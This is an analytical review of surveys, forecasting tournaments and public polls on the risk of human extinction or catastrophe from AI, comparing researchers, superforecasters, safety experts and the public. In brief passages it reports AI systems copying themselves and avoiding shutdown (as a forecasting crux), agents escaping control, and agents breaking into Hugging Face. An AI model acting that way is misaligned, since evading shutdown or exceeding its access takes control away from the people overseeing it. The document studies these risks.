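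Closer agreement would not make the guesses more accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 language models, built by 33 developers, that were given the same question. The median was 10%, and 90% of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models were trained on heavily overlapping text, which presumably includes reports of the human surveys, so their agreement adds little to what people had already written.

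### The one thing researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that probability questions are the wrong approach. In their view, such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hide how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people reply in their own words.

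The London survey team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. In the summer of 2024, they emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and received 4,260 usable replies. They offered no payment. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Grace puts it at 4%, which counts only the replies that the team analyzed. AI Impacts' own 15% counts anyone who answered at least one question, so a comparable figure for the London survey would fall between 4% and 7.6%.

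The open-ended question drew 3,718 answers, which the team sorted by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common category (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%.

How small that share looks depends partly on how the team divided the categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) are separate categories, but AI Impacts' extinction question would cover at least some of those answers. If it covered all of them, and nobody was counted in two of the categories, the total would be 8.4%, about the same as misinformation. A fair comparison would also merge the four categories of harmful or careless use, which total nearly 25%.

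Even the 3.4% is compatible with a median p(doom) of 5%, because a researcher can give extinction a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about something else. If all 4,260 researchers had put extinction at exactly 5%, the share who named it first could have been anything from none of them to all of them. More than half of the AI Impacts respondents said that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about each of six AI dangers, including false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. Someone who takes extinction seriously could still rank any of those above it.

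The London result is evidence against the claim that extinction is AI researchers' main concern, but the median estimate of 5% did not imply that it was.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further, concluding that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence, and that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. An article by team member Ananya Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, goes further still. A question that allows only one answer can't show that researchers are unconcerned about this threat, because it doesn't measure how worried they are about the options they didn't choose.

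Another of the team's results does not fit easily with the description of AI as "normal technology". In the survey, 51% of the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although AGI was left undefined and some may have had something modest in mind. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% versus 1%). But about 95% of those who expect AGI worried most about something else, which partly supports the team's reading. The advice to policymakers also assumes that governments should rank dangers by how many researchers name them first, a rule that would have led them to ignore most disasters that experts thought unlikely.

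### Tools, agents and unfamiliar words

Field tried to find out why AI researchers disagree so much by asking respondents whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers clustered into two outlooks, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. For example, respondents who thought people could always turn AI systems off also tended to call the talk of catastrophe overstated.

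Field's data show two directions in which respondents leaned, but the links between their views could be weak, and many respondents were near the middle. Field counted two statements as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average respondent was close to neutral on whether AI would remain a mere tool.

The statement that drew the most agreement, endorsed by 77% of respondents, was that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that a risk deserves researchers' concern and that it is often exaggerated. The 77% figure therefore should not be read as the share of respondents who were alarmed.

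Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research. A third of the sample had never heard of, or had only heard of, the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. That share was 58% for scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors) and 63% for instrumental convergence. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

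The respondents who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, in which case reading the research could raise concern. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the differences in opinion.

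A handful of respondents may have produced most of even that correlation between familiarity with AI safety vocabulary and agreement that the risks are overstated. Field's published percentages are consistent with eight AI safety researchers among the 86 people who gave their occupation, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program where Field was working. They rejected the idea that the risks are overstated much more firmly than the academics did, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale against 3.27. They presumably also knew the vocabulary from their work. If they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged a little over 1, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone outside the group.

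Causation could also run the other way, because people already worried about AI have a reason to read about its dangers. Unfamiliarity could also explain worry as well as scepticism. Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could just as fairly argue that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works.

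Knowing a term is also a poor measure of knowing the idea. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, the best-known example of it. Many of those who agreed had evidently come across the idea without the term or worked it out themselves.

The AI Impacts data can be used to check, in a much larger sample, whether learning about AI risk makes researchers worried. If it did, those who had thought about the subject a great deal should have given far higher probabilities than those who had barely considered it. According to AI Impacts, the first group's probabilities were similar or somewhat higher. Random assignment would be a better test than either survey. When Field gave people short readings about AI risk, their opinions hardly changed. Familiarity may well raise concern a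 little, but most of the disagreement seems to remain even among people who know the subject.

### Asking the people who work on safety

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine of them said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the typical answer from AI researchers in 2023.

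Some of the gap comes from what respondents counted as disempowerment. The question left out the AI Impacts condition that disempowerment be as severe as extinction, and respondents interpreted the term themselves. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future shaped by human values as disempowerment, even if humans were no longer around.

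The group thought an AI takeover quite probable but did not favor putting more resources into preventing it. When asked where the next resources should go, 43 of the 59 wanted more for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On AI systems taking over by themselves, the group leaned slightly toward spending less than at present, perhaps because others already work on it. The London survey also showed that people can rank a danger low without thinking it improbable.

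The main reason for the high numbers is surely selection. People seldom devote a career to preventing a catastrophe they consider fanciful, and the organizers chose their invitees from among people who had made this their career. The AI Impacts figures suggest that selecting worried people can raise an average substantially, even if they know no more than the others. The more worried half of the 1,321 researchers in that survey gave an average of at least 27%, not far from the summit's 34%. Audiences select themselves in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before it started, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey.

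The researchers' estimate may be biased, as well as the summit's. A student who decides that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to build it, and may go into safety work or leave the field. Those who stay have salaries and reputations that depend on AI being worth building, which gives them a motive to consider the danger remote. Nobody has measured how much these effects lower the researchers' estimate. They work against the bias that Dietterich's refusal illustrates, which raises the estimate because people who find the question silly don't submit their answers of zero.

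## Forecasting panels and their record

AI Impacts asks researchers for their guesses, but nobody tells them later whether they were right. Organizers of forecasting panels try to get more careful answers by questioning the same people repeatedly, paying them for good work, having them exchange reasons, and scoring their forecasts once the outcomes are known, although few panels do all of this.

The organizers also recruit superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Those tournaments mostly covered geopolitics and economics, over periods of up to about two years. It is unclear whether that skill carries over to predictions about AI systems that don't exist yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known panels on AI risk. Its researchers include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters.

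### How to score a forecast

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, compares AI forecasters with people using the Brier score, a common scoring rule for yes-or-no questions. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three years earlier, a panel of superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and specialists had given it 8.6%.

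| Forecaster | Stated probability | Score if AI reaches gold (as happened) | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| Specialists | 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Someone who always answers 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both groups scored much worse than someone who knew nothing and answered 50%. One bad score proves little, since about one in 43 events correctly given a 2.3% probability should happen, but a long run of bad scores would suggest poor forecasting.

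The rule also rewards honest forecasts. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by forecasting 20%. Forecasting 5% to look sceptical raises the expected score to about 0.18, and forecasting 50% raises it to 0.25.

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 against the outcome in time to pay the forecaster, so for long-range questions the institute had participants predict each other's answers and rewarded those who came closest. The participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the low estimates are right, because the method tests knowledge of the other participants rather than of the future. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

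### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT was released. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made predictions alone, then debated in teams and revised their forecasts, with bonuses for persuasive reasoning.

The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the organizers defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance to a lesser AI catastrophe, killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the specialists' figure was about four times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction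 from all causes combined, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Four months of argument hardly moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, consider this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. That tendency should be stronger on long-range questions, where no result will soon prove anyone wrong. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried the others were. The difference between their long-range and short-range forecasts could also arise without bias, since someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people would have expected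 fairly ordinary results for the next two years.

Recruitment and dropout may have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed for months of debate may have been unusually interested in existential risk. Some participants also said the discussions were not very good. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users, by which time the original question was largely forgotten.

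### Sceptics and worried experts

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* that the sides failed to converge partly because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. A smaller project that the institute ran in April and May 2023, before Alexander's post, offers some evidence on this. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. The worried experts were referred by effective altruists and by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking, and the median worried expert spent 31.

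The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public had given AI since the release of GPT-4, which was news rather than an argument from the sceptics. Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

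Both groups expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe damage. The sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group's reasoning started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

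The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make life miserable on average. The definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so it excluded permanent AI rule over a large and prosperous human population.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of some event at 20%. The sceptic's estimate of catastrophe rises to 3.37% if the event happens and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates must average to the original 1% (0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%), because someone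 who expected the evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average should have changed it already.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would alarm the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations rather than theory, while its absence would reassure the worried group, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. But participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only 1.2 points. The worried group's other leading cruxes concerned alignment research, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Progress on many ordinary AI tests, a major topic of public argument, was a weak crux for both groups.

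Because the project chose its 22 participants for their disagreement, it can't show how common each outlook is, but it does show that people can understand each other, talk for weeks and still give risk estimates that differ by a factor of more than 150. Many sceptics still considered their own estimates alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." In the earlier tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of an imaginary $10,000 for reducing existential risks.

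### The expert panel since 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a three-year project in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. The institute revised its report after readers commenting on its *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that it had misdescribed an early result. The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress, but the institute had presented the answers as the chance of each scenario. A panelist who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 30% of the panel to call it moderate, would answer 70% for "slow" even though they gave that scenario a 100% chance.

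The panel turned to catastrophe in May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period:

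| Progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are the closest thing to an update of the 2022 estimates, though they concern mass death rather than extinction and come from a different panel. The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would force governments to act before a larger one killed hundreds of millions of people.

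Superforecasters put a 70% chance on AI causing an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Their low estimates of extinction risk evidently do not come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

Weeks earlier, the panel had forecast when AGI would arrive, defined as affordable systems that outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so multiplying the medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047, although in 2022 they had expected slower AI progress than the experts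 did.

Scoring these questions will depend on their exact wording. Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released.

### The record on AI progress

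By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability: the Olympiad, mathematics problems, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved, while specialists gave 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI on all four, superforecasters by more each time.

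Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists were more optimistic about progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

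Forecasters continued to misjudge AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a member of the expert panel. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

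- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026, and was more bullish than most. AI reached 94% by September.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It was $100 billion by July.
- At the end of 2024, the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

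In the summer of 2025, the expert panel still gave only a 60% chance of AI solving or helping to solve such a problem by 2040. In spring 2026, when the earlier misses were already well known, the panel's median forecast for software tasks was that by December AI would complete, with 80% success, tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR reported 3.1 hours on May 8, while the survey was still open. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), another forecaster found that a prediction made in January for the same year already looked too conservative by early March. Even AI 2027, a scenario of unusually fast progress, was more accurate than most forecasts, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts quantitative progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace by July 2026.

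Todd's review is somewhat biased toward its conclusion, since he chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The timing also favors his conclusion, because in October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but hardly any could yet have proved too high. Nor are the misses independent. Progress sped up around 2024, and anyone who expected the slower earlier trend to return was wrong on nearly every benchmark. Still, several of these forecasts were off by years, which the choice of cutoff date can't explain.

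Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

### What the misses imply for extinction

The argument against the low estimates is that they may share a cause with the bad forecasts. Sceptics in the 2023 project relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction this century look very unlikely. The same assumption would have made a gold medal by 2025 look very unlikely too, and on that question, the one that could be checked, it was wrong. Superforecasters' track record was a particular reason to defer to them, but on AI it is now worse than that of the specialists they disagreed with.

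The expected speed of AI progress also directly affects the risk estimates. Suppose an expert accepts the panel's figures for the risk of catastrophe by 2100, which are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and ignores anything in between. With a 20% chance of rapid progress, the overall risk is 3.6%. If the surprises of 2026 raise that chance to 60%, the risk becomes 6.8%. Even certainty of rapid progress would raise it only to 10%, unless the expert also changed their mind about what such AI would do.

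Defenders of the low estimates can point out that most of the disagreement is about this second judgment. The sceptics already expected powerful AI by 2100, and progress on ordinary tests would have changed their risk estimates little. The tournament results also give the defenders some support, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the scored short-range questions and their estimates of existential risk. If poor forecasting produced low estimates, the least accurate participants should have given lower ones. But only four of the scored questions were about AI benchmarks, so a link specific to AI could have gone unnoticed.

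After the tournament, its organizers tried to measure the effect of timing by asking participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. Some or all of the rise could come from the wording rather than the assumption about timing, because the new question asked about human extinction without naming a cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' and experts' medians for extinction from all causes were also 1% and 6%.

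The bad forecasts therefore justify raising a low estimate, perhaps severalfold if it assumed AI would arrive late, but they don't justify replacing it with the worried group's 20%. Someone who expected superhuman AI in 2040 and thought people would keep it under control has learned little about control from a FrontierMath score. The superforecasters' reputation for accuracy is a weaker reason to accept their numbers than it was in 2022, but the benchmark results neither support nor refute their arguments, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places.

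Scoring the forecasts will not directly show which group is right. If humanity survives to 2100, the specialists' 3% gets a Brier score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% gets 0.00001, a trivial difference. If we could watch a hundred Earths, we should expect about three to perish if the specialists are right, and there is a 68% chance that none would if the superforecasters are right. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but nobody yet knows how well their skill holds up on less ordinary ones, which was also the problem with superforecasters.

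*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recommends against using a single probability. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Reporting both figures instead of one shows how much is unknown. For AI, a range would show that estimates of 0.38% and 3% may rest on equally little evidence, though a government would still have to decide which end of the range to act on. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, defends collecting single estimates because people will keep debating these risks and should be able to track how beliefs change.

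More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9%. The METR crux from the 2023 project has the same deadline, and it is more directly relevant to extinction because it concerns dangerous behavior rather than test scores.

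## Polls of the public

Most people have no forecasting record and have spent little time on arguments about superintelligence. Their opinions matter because voters can push governments to restrict AI or leave it alone. Pollsters usually ask how concerned people are, whether AI is moving too fast, and what companies or governments should do about it, but seldom ask for probabilities.

### How worried people are

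For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,202 American adults in September 2026, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In total, 73% were concerned, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers, so nobody can sign up to take part.

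The words "could potentially" make it easy to say yes. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance can truthfully say they are somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival. When YouGov asked in March 2026 whether people were concerned that "a technology" *will* cause the end of the human race, 41% were concerned and 45% were not. YouGov's question also did not name AI, and YouGov uses an opt-in panel. There was also a lot of news about AI agents escaping control in the six months between the polls. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to the 32-point difference.

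The share is lower still when it counts only people who call the outcome likely. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, though just 6% placed AI among their top two issues. This is compatible with the 73% figure, but a newspaper describing how many Americans expect a catastrophe should use a number close to 27%.

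Headlines blur the distinction between judging that AI poses a risk and fearing it. On September 16, 2026, Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The same day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said about two-thirds of respondents warned of a "moderate risk". If both articles are about the same poll, which seems likely, Common Dreams presented a judgment about risk as fear.

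Respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were more likely to say they were concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing the harm (33%). They had to choose between the two, so the 52% may also worry about agents. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

### General attitudes and the pace of development

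Polls about AI in general are more common than polls about extinction. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that all used random samples. Every one of them had more negative answers than positive ones, but the size of the majority depended on the answers available:

- Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. It offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% took. Of the rest, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited.
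- Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults in March 2026 and asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in their daily lives. With no middle answer on offer, 55% said harm and 34% said good.
- Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 adults in May 2026. They did offer a middle answer, and again only 9% chose the positive one.

The positive share was almost four times as high in Quinnipiac's poll as in Pew's, probably less because support for AI had grown than because many people with mixed feelings lean toward optimism when they have to choose. Results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania fall in between. Its *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers two survey rounds of about 1,300 adults each, one in late winter and one in summer. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 42% expected AI's effect on the country over the next decade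 to be negative, 17% expected it to be positive, and about four in ten said neither.

In two 2026 polls, nearly two-thirds of respondents said AI was developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. Seven months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gave figures of 63% for too quickly, 2% for too slowly, and 19% for about right.

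The two polls had similar overall results on the main question, but Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about 66% in the AP-NORC poll. Either opinion softened during a year of alarming news, which would be surprising, or people who are unsure mostly choose "about right" or "too slowly" when a poll doesn't offer "not sure". Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers "not sure" on AI because the subject isn't on most people's minds, and that around a fifth of respondents choose it on some questions.

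### What has moved since 2023

Rethink Priorities, a research organization with ties to effective altruism, polled about 2,400 American adults in April 2023. It found that 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI development and 25% opposed one. About 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, and about 72% said they worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives.

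Support for a pause is higher in recent polls, in the mid-sixties, and The Argument's 27% is a little above Rethink Priorities' 22%. But the polls differ in wording and samples, so they don't establish a rise. Repeated questions from the same pollster are better evidence of change. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* goes back to 2021. Quinnipiac University Poll's series on harm in daily life starts with *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* each compare two dates.

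| Share of Americans | Earlier | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 | 52% in June |
| Expect AI to do them more harm than good day to day (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September |
| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September |
| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September |
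| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% in late 2024 | 30% in August |

Pew's figure jumped in the year that ChatGPT became famous and has hardly moved since, although AI systems in 2026 can do far more than those of 2023. The share who were more excited than concerned halved over the whole period, from 18% to 9%. Pew's 2021 introduction to the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and was later changed, so the earliest figure is slightly less comparable. Quinnipiac's figure for Americans who expect AI to harm them day to day rose by 11 points in a year, then stayed flat from March to September 2026, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during that period.

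Answers to other questions did become more negative in 2026. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October, in which negative expectations about AI's effect on the environment and on schools rose sharply. Gallup found that attitudes became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years. Pew's main series shows no improvement in those two years, which is a good reason not to draw conclusions from any one trend.

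Public opinion of AI turned negative early and has stayed negative. People have become angrier and have added new complaints, and worry about extinction has risen among liberals. The evidence that the warnings of the past three years changed the public's mind about superintelligence is weaker than the headlines suggest.

### Party, age and sex

The YouGov figures are the clearest sign that AI is becoming a partisan subject. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 they were 17 points less concerned, entirely because liberals had become more concerned. Labow reports a similar gap on pace, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that AI is developing too quickly. In the Rutgers poll of late 2024, however, 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans.

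Democrats and Republicans probably traded places in two years because a Republican president took office and sided with the AI industry, leading some people to answer questions about AI partly as questions about him. Nothing about the technology explains the reversal. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of Donald Trump's handling of AI. The partisan gap is much smaller when the question concerns a goal. For example, similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

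Age makes more difference than party in some polls. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of likely voters, 41% of those aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The gap may be closing, because both Gallup and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that young adults have become more wary. Their new worries are largely about jobs, schools and the environment, so some of them may have no opinion about AI takeover.

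Women are more worried than men. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, reported that men made up about two-thirds of the small group who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead under normal business conditions or faster.

Using AI does not seem to reduce worry about it much. In the Rutgers poll, 48% of people who use AI every day said they were worried about it, compared with 50% of all respondents.

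### The same questions, asked of experts

Comparisons between experts and the public usually rely on answers to different questions. Pew avoided this in 2024 by asking 1,013 AI experts in the United States, identified through conference programs, the same standard question it asks the public. Of the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited, compared with 11% and 51% of the public that year.

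On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public thought a serious AI disaster by 2050 much less likely than the experts did. An expert can expect disasters and still be excited about AI if they also expect it to cure diseases and make the world much richer. Many members of the public expect smaller benefits, so even a modest risk seems to them not worth taking. They may also be thinking about their jobs, which the panel's question did not cover.

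Pew's experts work in AI, so their enthusiasm may partly reflect who enters the field. They nonetheless agreed with the public on regulation, with 56% of experts and 58% of the public worrying more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Gallup polled 37 countries and found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In Ipsos's 32-country survey for 2026, people in Asia and Latin America tended to be more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's present effect on society mixed, but 35% called it negative and 10% positive.

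Gault (2026) notes in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West". This is a comparison of countries, so it doesn't show that individuals become afraid of AI once they know it well. The Rutgers figures point against that, since daily users in the United States are about as worried as everyone else. Rich countries also differ from poor ones in many other ways, such as having citizens with more comfortable jobs to lose and a generally more pessimistic view of the future.

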